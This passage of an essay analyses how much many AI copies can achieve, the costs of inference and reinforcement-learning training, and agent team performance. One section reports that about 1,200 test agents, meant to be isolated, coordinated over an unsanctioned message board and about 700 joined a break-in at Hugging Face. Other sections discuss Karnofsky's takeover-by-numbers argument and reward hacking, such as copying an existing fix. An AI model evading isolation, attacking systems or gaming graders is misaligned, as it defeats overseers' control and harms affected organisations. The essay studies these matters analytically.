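*S* = *S*<sub>min</sub> × (1 + *B*<sub>crit</sub>/*B*)

where *S*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number of updates that would be enough with unlimited examples, and *B*<sub>crit</sub> is a number that depends on the task. When *B* is small, doubling it nearly halves the number of updates. When *B* is much larger than *B*<sub>crit</sub>, further examples mostly repeat what the average already shows.

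Suppose each copy contributes one example per update and *B*<sub>crit</sub> is 10,000. Ten thousand copies would need twice the minimum number of updates, and a million would need 1.01 times the minimum, so the extra 990,000 copies would make learning only about twice as fast. *B*<sub>crit</sub> tends to be larger for difficult tasks with noisy feedback, so a million copies might be more useful there. They would also be useful if they were learning many different things, because the rule concerns progress on one objective.

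Pooling also requires the copies to learn while they work, and most deployed models don't. Many tasks give no clear signal of whether the model did well, customers may not want a model to learn from their private data, and a malicious user could try to teach it something harmful. Each change to the weights can also alter the model's behaviour on other tasks, so a cautious developer would have to repeat the safety tests.

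There are exceptions where feedback is quick and plentiful. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes one. Cursor makes software for programmers, and its Tab model, which suggests changes to code, handled more than 400 million requests a day. The company trained the model with reinforcement learning on whether people accepted its suggestions, and each cycle of releasing a new version and collecting fresh data took about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. This resembles the pooled learning Hinton describes, but for one narrow task, with millions of people supplying the feedback.

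Updates from different jobs can also interfere with one another. One copy may learn that a client writes dates with the day first, while another learns that a different client puts the month first. Averaging the two updates could leave every copy less certain than before, unless the model also learns which client each rule applies to. Neural networks also suffer from a related problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages performance on an old one. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training data, but the copies then have to keep relearning things they already knew.

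## What many copies achieve together

A developer that has just trained a large model has enough hardware to run many copies of it. By a rough calculation, the computing power used to train Llama 3 could run about 140,000 copies at human speed for a year. Many copies can do far more than one when the work divides into independent parts and somebody can check the results, but a team of copies often does worse than a single copy when each step depends on the one before.

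### Counting the copies

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text. Two of these compute the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to change the weights. Producing a token takes only the first two. If a model has *N* weights and its developer trains it on *D* tokens, training takes 6*ND* operations and each output token takes 2*N*. The computing used for training could therefore produce

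6*ND*/2*N* = 3*D*

tokens of output. The number of weights cancels out because a larger model costs more to run but also cost proportionally more to train.

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and the same computing would generate about three times as many, or 45 trillion. A copy that writes 10 tokens per second, roughly the speed of human thought, writes about 316 million tokens in a year. Generating 45 trillion tokens would therefore take about 140,000 copies one year, or 1.7 million copies one month. A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so 140,000 copies would work as many hours in a year as about 600,000 people.

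The blog Planned Obsolescence reached a similar number for GPT-4 by another method. It assumed that OpenAI used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over four months to train the model and that generating each token takes 10<sup>12</sup>. The training hardware could then produce about 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second, or 100,000 copy-years over four months. The hardware could not store 300,000 sets of weights, but batching lets many copies share one set. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the number of copies in the "millions" in 2024, according to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

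The real number could be several times smaller than 140,000. The calculation assumes that chips are as busy during inference as during training, but during inference they spend much of their time fetching weights. If, to take illustrative figures, they used 40% of their arithmetic capacity in training and only 10% in inference, the number would fall to about 35,000.

Long texts reduce it too, because the model does some arithmetic on every earlier token each time it writes a new one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, approximate the operations per token as

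2 × (*N* + 2*LdT*)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of activations per token at each layer, and *T* is the length of the text so far. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has 80 layers and 8,192 activations at each. With 100,000 tokens of text, each new token takes nearly three times as much arithmetic as the simple rule allows, which would leave about 50,000 copies.

Later training stages increase the number of copies that can run. Developers now use a good deal of computing for reinforcement learning, and the same hardware can run copies. If the later stages doubled the total computing, they would also double the number of copies.

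### Karnofsky's several hundred million

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, reached a far larger number while arguing that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering it. He supposed that the first human-level AI would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. Its developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

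That is more than 2,000 times the Llama estimate, and the whole gap comes from the amount of training data his numbers imply. At 10 tokens per second, 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second is 10<sup>13</sup> per token, which implies a model with 5 trillion weights. Training it with 10<sup>30</sup> operations would take about 33 quadrillion tokens, about 2,200 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. Karnofsky didn't put it this way. He based both numbers on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the requirements of human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain.

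Nobody has that much text. A commenter on Karnofsky's post guessed that developers could find at most 1,000 times the roughly 300 billion tokens OpenAI used for GPT-3. That limit would be about 300 trillion tokens, or roughly 2.9 million copy-years. The commenter expected the number of copies to grow for a few years and then level off, while the quality of their work kept improving. Planned Obsolescence had forecast tens of millions of copies two generations after GPT-4, but its forecast depended on the assumption that each generation would train on ten times as much data as the last.

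However, models can also use reinforcement learning to train on practice they generate themselves, and a long enough run could involve far more tokens than people have ever written. Karnofsky's number is possible if most training comes to take this form.

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* raises two practical doubts. At 2021 prices, 10<sup>30</sup> operations would cost about 10 trillion dollars, a tenth of the world's annual output, although computing should be much cheaper by 2036. It may also be hard to find useful work for hundreds of millions of new workers within a year, because new drugs and machines have to go through prototypes, trials and regulators before they can be sold. The post still argues that an AI takeover is plausible and that Karnofsky's argument doesn't need such large numbers.

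### The objection from expensive reasoning

All these counts assume that a copy can match a person by writing about 10 tokens per second. Models that reason at length before answering may need many more. *Scaling inference*, an essay written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, reports that o3 at its best cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. It predicts that such models will cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed, which makes Karnofsky's scenario much less plausible. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) noted that within a few months the published estimate for a cheaper setting of o3 had risen from $20 to $200 per task, so the $3,000 had presumably become $30,000.

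Forethought explains that if a model needs 100 times as much inference for each task, the same hardware can run only 1% as many copies. A 1,000-fold increase would cut Karnofsky's 300 million copies to 300,000, and the Llama estimate from 140,000 to 140. Forethought adds that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Researchers would then have some time to study the systems before they changed society.

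But a higher cost per task doesn't always make a model more expensive relative to a human worker. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes between models that use more computing because they take on larger tasks and models that use more relative to what a person would cost. If a model spends ten times as much on a job that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to the person's is unchanged. Task size doesn't explain the cost of the o3 result, because people solve the puzzles in minutes.

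Falling prices weaken the objection. *Scaling inference* says that inference costs were falling about tenfold each year. Even at the fourfold annual rate that Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, falling prices would offset a thousandfold increase in cost within five years. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $50 per million output tokens, a copy writing 10 tokens per second costs $1.80 an hour, or about $16,000 for a year of continuous use. The text it reads costs extra, and agents often read far more than they write. A system that needed ten times as many tokens to match a person would cost $18 an hour, which is still competitive with many wages, but one that needed 1,000 times as many would cost $1,800 an hour.

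Developers can also train a model to give answers directly that previously took a lot of computation to reach. The writer Gwern, in a comment on *Scaling inference*, argued that the main use of a reasoning model that takes a lot of computation to run is to produce training data for its successor. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, training its network to predict the results of a computationally intensive search. The computation needed for a new ability may therefore fall sharply within a generation or two of models.

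o3 was expensive partly because it used many copies. In its most expensive setting, it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%.

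Brown and colleagues tested this by giving the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 a collection of real faults in published software. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each. With 250 attempts at each fault, it produced at least one fix that passed the tests for 56% of them, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model also fixed more than one attempt with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% compared with 26.7%) and cost about a fifth as much in total.

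Yet 56% is much lower than the formula gives. If every fault had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, ten attempts would have fixed about 82% of them, and 250 would have fixed practically all. The chance must have varied widely between faults, and for many it was probably close to zero. In other tests, the share of problems solved often rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in attempts, so each further gain of the same size took about ten times as many attempts as the last.

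Extra attempts don't help a model that lacks the ability altogether. Brown and colleagues also tried Pythia, a family of small models, on problems from programming competitions, and none of the models solved any, even with 10,000 attempts. Vinge's objection that a fast dog is still a dog applies equally to running many copies of a model.

The right answer also has to be recognised among the attempts. A computer can do this for a formal proof, and tests can do it reasonably well for software, but many questions have no such check. Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model mathematics problems and tried several ways of choosing among its answers, such as taking the most common one or the one that another model rated highest. With 100 attempts, at least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 this rose to 98.4%. Over the same increase, the selection method that improved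 most went only from choosing a right answer for 40.5% of the problems to 41.4%. Taking the most common answer misses a right answer that the model produces only once in a thousand attempts.

A related problem is that imperfect tests can pass more incorrect solutions than correct ones. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and that the tests mistakenly pass one incorrect attempt in 100. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 10 correct ones and 100 incorrect ones will pass, so a passing solution has only about a 9% chance of being correct. Making more attempts doesn't raise that chance. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of the software faults gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same fix.

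### Shared mistakes

Voting works well when the voters make different mistakes. If 101 copies each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge and differ only in what they have read and in the random choice of tokens.

A standard formula in statistics shows how much this matters. When people average the judgements of *n* sources whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the result is only as reliable as the average of

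*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent sources. If the correlation is just 0.1, ten thousand copies are worth about ten independent judges, and so are a million copies.

Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how 71 models answered four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second set of 349 models, the same comparison gave 42% against 13%. The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes coincided, even after allowing for shared developers and designs.

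*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a stronger effect on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

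A shared flaw in the models doesn't fully explain these figures, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably choose them too. The vote on Colombian law also gave weaker models' answers the same weight as the best model's. Still, copies of a single model should agree on their mistakes at least as often as different models do. Earlier research cited by Kim, Garg and colleagues found that one model's programs vary less than the programs it learned from, and that changing its instructions or randomness settings didn't solve the problem.

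Shared mistakes also make copies poor at checking one another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model often accepted a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. As a result, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A second copy can catch a chance slip by the first, but it will usually miss an error that comes from their shared training. Running a program or an experiment is a better check because the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

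### Which tasks suit a team

So far the copies have all tried the same problem. They can also divide a job between them, and whether this helps depends mostly on the job. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They organised the teams in four ways:

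- In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their results together.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator assigned the work and reviewed it.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents discussed the work with one another.
- A hybrid team had a coordinator but also allowed some direct discussion.

The table compares the best and worst kinds of team with a single agent. The percentages are relative changes, so a rise from 0.349 to 0.631 is shown as 80.8%.

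| Tasks | Single agent's average score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Searching the web | 0.318 | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Common office tasks | 0.629 | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line computer work | 0.344 | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software faults | 0.522 | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
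| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The financial questions split easily into separate tasks. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third examined the effect on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and ran out of steps before it got far with any of them.

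In Minecraft, a video game in which players make objects from raw materials, each step in making an object depended on the one before. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up much of its budget on messages about those two jobs.

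Large gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving an average loss of 0.3% across all the tasks and types of team. Teams tended to do worse once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time, since there was less to gain and coordination still had drawbacks. The smallest differences in the table may be due to chance, particularly for software faults and command-line work, where each combination of model and team was tested on only 20 problems.

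A more important limitation is that Kim, Gu and colleagues gave a team and a single agent the same total number of steps, so each team member had fewer. This is a fair way to compare forms of organisation, but a developer with 140,000 copies does not need to limit steps in this way. A team that does worse than a single agent with the same total might do better if every member had as many steps as the single agent.

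*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an Anthropic system in which a lead agent plans an investigation and sends several others to search at the same time. On Anthropic's own tests, a team led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. It did best on questions with many separate parts, such as finding the board members of every information-technology company in a share index. But it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a separate test of web browsing, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from doing more work, and splitting the task among agents may have helped mainly by making room for that work.

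### Why larger teams are harder to run

A larger team can be slower. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late project makes it later, because newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Copies of a model don't need this training, since they start with the same knowledge, but they still have to tell one another what they are doing. A team of *n* has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 28 for eight agents, 496 for 32, and almost 10 billion for 140,000.

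Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose. The researchers describe eight as the most efficient size, but total token use kept rising as teams grew, so a single agent used the fewest tokens to build the same application. This part of the study measured only token use, so the larger teams might have produced better applications.

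Wu and colleagues then tried an arrangement that Brooks had recommended, in which specialists report to a coordinator and rarely talk to one another directly. Its results and token use were similar to those of other systems, but it took longer to finish.

A very large group would need several layers of coordinators. If each coordinator supervised ten agents, 140,000 workers would need about 15,600 coordinators in six layers. That adds 11% to the number of agents, but every report would have to be summarised six times to reach the top. If each summary kept 90% of what mattered, the top coordinator would receive about 53% of it. Copies could lose less by passing on their full notes or cached states, although a coordinator can process only a limited amount of text at once.

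Agents also fail at teamwork in more ordinary ways. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups: badly specified tasks or roles, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the result. For example, an agent may ignore what another has told it, repeat a step the team has already finished, or declare the job done too early. Human teams make the same mistakes. Better models and instructions should reduce these failures, but better teamwork cannot make a strictly sequential task parallel.

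### Two large groups in 2026

Software porting, which means rewriting a working program for another language or system, is a nearly ideal task for many copies of an AI. In 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of a JavaScript tool called Bun, ported 535,496 lines of its code in 11 days. He was the only engineer and ran about 50 AI workflows. They averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read carefully in that time.

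A port avoids most of the difficulties that slow teams down. The old program already defines what each part should do, so agents can work on different parts without having to agree on a design, and its tests can show whether the new version behaves the same way. A new program of the same size would require many decisions that affect every part. The speed of the port is therefore weak evidence about how quickly 50 workflows could invent something.

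In July 2026, a much larger group of OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

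A shared board lets an agent post a finding once for all the others to read, so 1,200 agents don't have to communicate separately across some 719,000 possible pairs. The agents posted an average of nearly 60 messages and files each, so none could have followed everything closely without putting much of its effort into reading. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can combine their efforts without a person to organise them, but not how much the numbers helped, since there was no comparison with a smaller group. About 500 of the agents never joined the attack, so a shared channel was not enough to make the whole group act together.

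## What it costs an AI to acquire a specialised skill

A developer has to train a skill into a model before running many copies that have it. Models usually need far more practice than people to learn a skill. Training can still be faster, because computers get through the practice quickly, and cost less per worker, because every copy can use the result. This advantage is largest for skills that a computer can grade.

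### Skill without intelligence

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this definition, a developer can make a system highly skilled without making it intelligent, either by building in the knowledge, as engineers did with Deep Blue, or by training it on an enormous amount of data.

Chollet imagines a program that stores situations along with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations it could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to deal with anything really new. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had some of the same weakness. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but only in a restricted version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100.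 When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

People can also gain a narrow skill through practice without a comparable gain in intelligence. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes a student who could at first repeat 7 random digits from memory, and 79 after more than 200 hours of training.

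Chollet turns the definition into a formula. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence, and the total is an average over a chosen range of tasks. The first two terms are how much the task matters and how well the system learns to do it. The others have more technical meanings:

- Generalisation difficulty is how much the simplest program that does perfectly in training would have to change to do well in new situations. It is 0 if the new situations require nothing new, and at most 1.
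- Priors are the share of the solution that the system had before training began.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the training offers. The same lesson counts again if a slow learner failed to absorb it the first time.

Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. If one needs 0.3 units of experience and the other needs 2.3, the first scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the second scores 0.5/(0.2 + 2.3) = 0.2. By this measure, the first is five times as intelligent. In practice nobody can calculate the exact values, because they depend on the shortest possible program for each task and there is no general method for finding it. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to designing tests.

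Chollet does not claim that this is the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning.

The formula also leaves out the time, energy and computing that learning takes. Chollet lists these as other kinds of efficiency that researchers might want to measure. An AI could therefore score poorly on his definition and still learn with little time, energy or computing, which matters to an employer.

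### Four meanings of "cheap"

A skill can be cheap to acquire in at least four senses:

- **Examples:** the learner needs little practice. This is sample efficiency, and it is closest to what Chollet means by intelligence.
- **Calendar time:** the learner is ready soon.
- **Money:** the training costs little in total.
- **Cost per skilled worker:** the training costs little once divided among everyone who ends up with the skill.

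AI has often needed far more examples than people do to learn a skill. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) compares the Go champion Lee Sedol with AlphaGo, the program that beat him. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games, while AlphaGo had learned from 100 million or more, at least 2,000 times as many. After only a few games, a person can beat someone who has just learned the rules.

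AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero shows how a system can need far more examples than a person and still learn faster. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess and had it play against itself, starting with random moves. Before each move, it ran a search that simulated 800 continuations, and its neural network learned to predict which move the search would choose and how the game would end.

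AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or nearly 1,400 every second. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. In a later match of 100 games, it won 28 and drew the other 72.

Even the fastest human learners take years to master chess. Magnus Carlsen became a grandmaster at 13, five years after he began to practise seriously (Gobet and Ereku, 2014, *Checkmate to deliberate practice*). Hambrick and colleagues cite a survey of 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires. Those who had become masters, a level below grandmaster, estimated that it took them between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. AlphaZero played more than 1,800 times as many games as a person would play in 23,608 hours at one game an hour.

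| Meaning of "cheap" | Human chess expert | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Thousands of hours of practice | 44 million games |
| Calendar time | Five years of serious practice for Carlsen | 9 hours |
| Money | Years of coaching, travel and living costs | About $91,000, if each chip cost $2 an hour |
| Cost of a second expert | The same again | The cost of copying a file and running it |

The cost estimate assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour and leaves out the researchers' salaries and earlier failed experiments. The nine hours of training don't include the years spent developing the method. The number of games understates what a human player learns, because players also study books and work with coaches, whereas AlphaZero had only the rules.

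Training a person is also less certain to work. Several players have spent more than 20,000 hours on chess without becoming masters, according to *Answering research questions without calculating the mean*. The cost of producing a human expert therefore includes training the people who don't succeed.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play anything else. But the same method, with almost the same settings, took 12 hours to train a network for shogi and 34 hours for Go. If a developer can train a network in a new skill in a day or two, it matters less that existing skills don't transfer.

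A specialised skill can also reduce the amount of search a task needs. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network had learned which moves were promising. This fits Sotala's argument that a specialised part of a mind can outperform a general-purpose one by using regularities in its problem. He thought that a mind able to design such parts for itself might eventually outperform people in any field, even without faster hardware.

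### How developers train a skill into a language model

Most work is not a board game with exact rules and a clear winner. To train a language model in a practical skill, developers have to create something that resembles a game. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, including founders of companies that build these training materials. The process works roughly as follows:

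1. The developer chooses tasks that a computer can grade, such as repairing a program so that it passes its tests.
2. Engineers build an environment, which is a piece of software in which the model can act. For office work, this might be a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website.
3. The model attempts each task many times, for example 64 or 128.
4. A grader scores every attempt. It may run tests, compare the answer with a known solution, or use another language model to apply a list of criteria.
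5. The training program adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
6. The updated model tries again, and moves on to harder tasks as it improves.

One common method for the fifth step is called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. It compares the attempts at a single task with one another. If attempt *i* has a reward of *r<sub>i</sub>*, the program gives it a weight of

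*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − *m*)/*s*

where *m* is the average reward for all the attempts and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose that 2 out of 64 attempts succeed, and that a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. Each success then has a weight of about 5.6 and each failure has a weight of −0.18, so the rare successes have a large influence. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

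The tasks therefore have to be the right difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3% at the start. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, but at 0.1% the chance is only 6%, and most of the computing produces no improvement. Training on easier tasks can help the model solve harder ones, but only if the difficulty rises gradually. Once the model succeeds at a task about 70% of the time, a developer might drop it.

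This way of learning gets very little information from each attempt. When 2 attempts in 64 succeed, learning whether an attempt passed gives about 0.2 bits. According to Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, the record of one attempt at a demanding task averages around 100,000 tokens. The grade doesn't identify which of those tokens caused the failure, so finding them requires comparing many attempts. A person who fails once can often work out what went wrong and avoid the mistake next time.

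When good solutions are easier to obtain than a reliable grader, developers can instead use ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate successful examples from people or from its own best attempts.

### What the training costs

The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that a website copy used to train AI costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A detailed copy of a complicated product such as the messaging service Slack can cost around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and a few cost $20,000. A customer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

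The computing used to train a model on a task often costs more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize of about $2,400 in computing per task. The estimate is plausible, although Mechanize builds training tasks and so has a commercial reason to argue that developers should buy expensive ones. At Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens, an attempt of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50. Mechanize expected costs to rise about fivefold within a year as attempts became longer. That would bring the cost of an attempt to $7.50, and $2,400 would pay for 320 attempts.

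These figures give a rough price for a whole skill. A developer who needs one $300,000 environment and 2,850 tasks at $1,000 each, and who spends $2,400 on computing for each task, would pay about $10 million in total. A simpler skill that needs only a $20,000 environment and 200 tasks would cost $700,000 at the same cost per task.

Reported costs for complete training runs cover a similar range. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub to make reinforcement learning accessible* (2025), a summary of an interview with Prime Intellect's Will Brown, puts a meaningful run at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Miststack's *RL Environments* reports an Epoch AI estimate that the first stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, took 6.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and cost about $1 million. On H100 GPUs rented at $2 an hour each, that many operations would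 cost about $850,000 at 40% of the GPUs' capacity, or $3.4 million at 10%. Training a model in many skills at once costs more. *RL Environments* also reports the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that all of Llama 3.1's post-training cost more than $50 million.

Large developers can afford many runs of this size. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A $10 million training run would be about a thousandth of that.

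Developers rarely publish both the cost of training a particular skill and the resulting gain, so it is harder to say how much improvement the money buys. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, its first reasoning model, the largest improvements were in fields with checkable answers, according to SemiAnalysis. In one example of a measured gain in a single task, programmers accepted suggestions from Cursor's Tab model 28% more often after it was trained.

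### When the training pays for itself

Suppose it costs $10 million to train a model in a skill and $500,000 to train one human expert. Without running costs, the AI training pays for itself at

10,000,000/500,000 = 20 copies

Training 20 people costs the same amount. With 2,000 copies, the training costs only $5,000 per worker, while a person still costs $500,000.

Running costs can change the result a great deal. If *F* is the cost of training the model, *H* the cost of training a person, *w* the person's yearly salary, *r* the yearly cost of running a copy and *T* the number of years they work, the break-even number of copies is

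*n* = *F*/(*H* + *T*(*w* − *r*))

If the denominator is zero or negative, the AI never breaks even. The table assumes a salary of $100,000, 2,000 hours of work and a period of one year. It uses GPT-6 Astra's standard price, at which a copy writing 10 tokens per second costs $1.80 an hour.

| Tokens per second needed to match a person | Yearly running cost per copy | Copies needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
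| 10 | $3,600 | 17 |
| 1,000 | $360,000 | 42 |
| 2,000 | $720,000 | Never |

(The larger numbers are total tokens for an hour's worth of human work, divided by an hour. Several instances could share the writing.)

Running costs matter more over a longer period because an employer pays them every year, while a person's training is a one-time cost. A copy that cost $360,000 a year would never break even. Over ten years, it would cost $3.6 million, compared with $1.5 million for the person's training and salary.

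That result assumes constant prices, but Epoch AI points out in a post that the price of a given capability falls quickly. If it fell by a factor of four each year, a rate Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, the same copy would cost about $480,000 over ten years, and the AI would break even at 10 copies.

A developer may also have to retrain the skill for each new model. If the developer repeated the whole $10 million run every year for the 30 years of a human career, training would cost $300 million and break even at 600 copies. Reusing the same environments and tasks should make later runs cheaper.

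There also has to be enough work for the copies. Twenty copies would have little to do if their skill were repairing one rare kind of antique clock, but thousands could work in accounting or programming.

### Skills that are harder to train

The break-even calculation assumes that $10 million is enough to produce the skill, which may not be true if nobody can build a good grader. Even in programming, some solutions that pass the tests are much better designed than others.

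A faulty grader can also teach the wrong skill. Barber and Denain's interviewees were especially worried about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to repair a program might find a later version of the code that already contains the repair. Builders often have to correct a grader many times before such tricks stop working.

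Slow feedback can also make a skill hard to acquire. AlphaZero's training updated the network 700,000 times in nine hours, or about 22 times a second. If a skill such as managing a team needed only 1,000 updates, but each required a week to see how the team performed, the training would take 19 years, however many copies took part. The developer could use simulated teams, but the model would then learn to manage the simulation, including anything unrealistic about it.

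Some practice is also dangerous, because a beginner's mistakes could injure a patient or damage a power station. Human beginners make mistakes too, but they need fewer attempts than an AI, so they do less harm while learning. Poor sample efficiency is therefore a much greater disadvantage when every example is slow, expensive or risky.

Practice may predict human skill less well at work, too. In an earlier analysis of 88 studies, Hambrick and colleagues found that the amount of deliberate practice explained 24% of the differences in performance in games but only 1% in professions. Poor feedback at work could be one reason, though practice and performance are also harder to measure there.

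Another objection is that narrow training may not transfer to other work. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks were easy to create but did less to improve other abilities. But SemiAnalysis describes how OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to. It combined other skills, such as enlarging parts of the picture and reasoning about what they showed.

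Training might be affordable even if learning one skill never helped an AI learn another. If the economy contained 10,000 separate skills and each cost $10 million to train, the total would be $100 billion, about two and a half years of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending at its recent rate. Finding people to create the training tasks would be harder. At 2,850 tasks per skill and ten hours of work per task, creating them would take more than 140,000 person-years. Barber and Denain's interviewees already considered managing these workers and checking their tasks a serious bottleneck. The calculation also covers only skills for which somebody can build a grader.

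A human employee keeps learning after formal training ends. Over several months, a new accountant learns which clients pay late and which instructions the manager doesn't really mean, without anyone having to design a grader. A deployed model usually has to rely on notes or on the text it is currently processing. Whether that is a serious handicap depends on how well the model can learn from them.

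### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an AI learns in an unfamiliar environment. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the objects do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games don't require language or specialised knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

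Each game has several levels, and later levels combine earlier rules in more difficult ways. *Schema* (2026) gives the scoring formula. For a game with *L* levels, of which the player completes the first *k*, the score is roughly

(sum for levels 1 to *k* of *l* × min(1.15, (*h<sub>l</sub>*/*a<sub>l</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>))/(1 + 2 + … + *L*)

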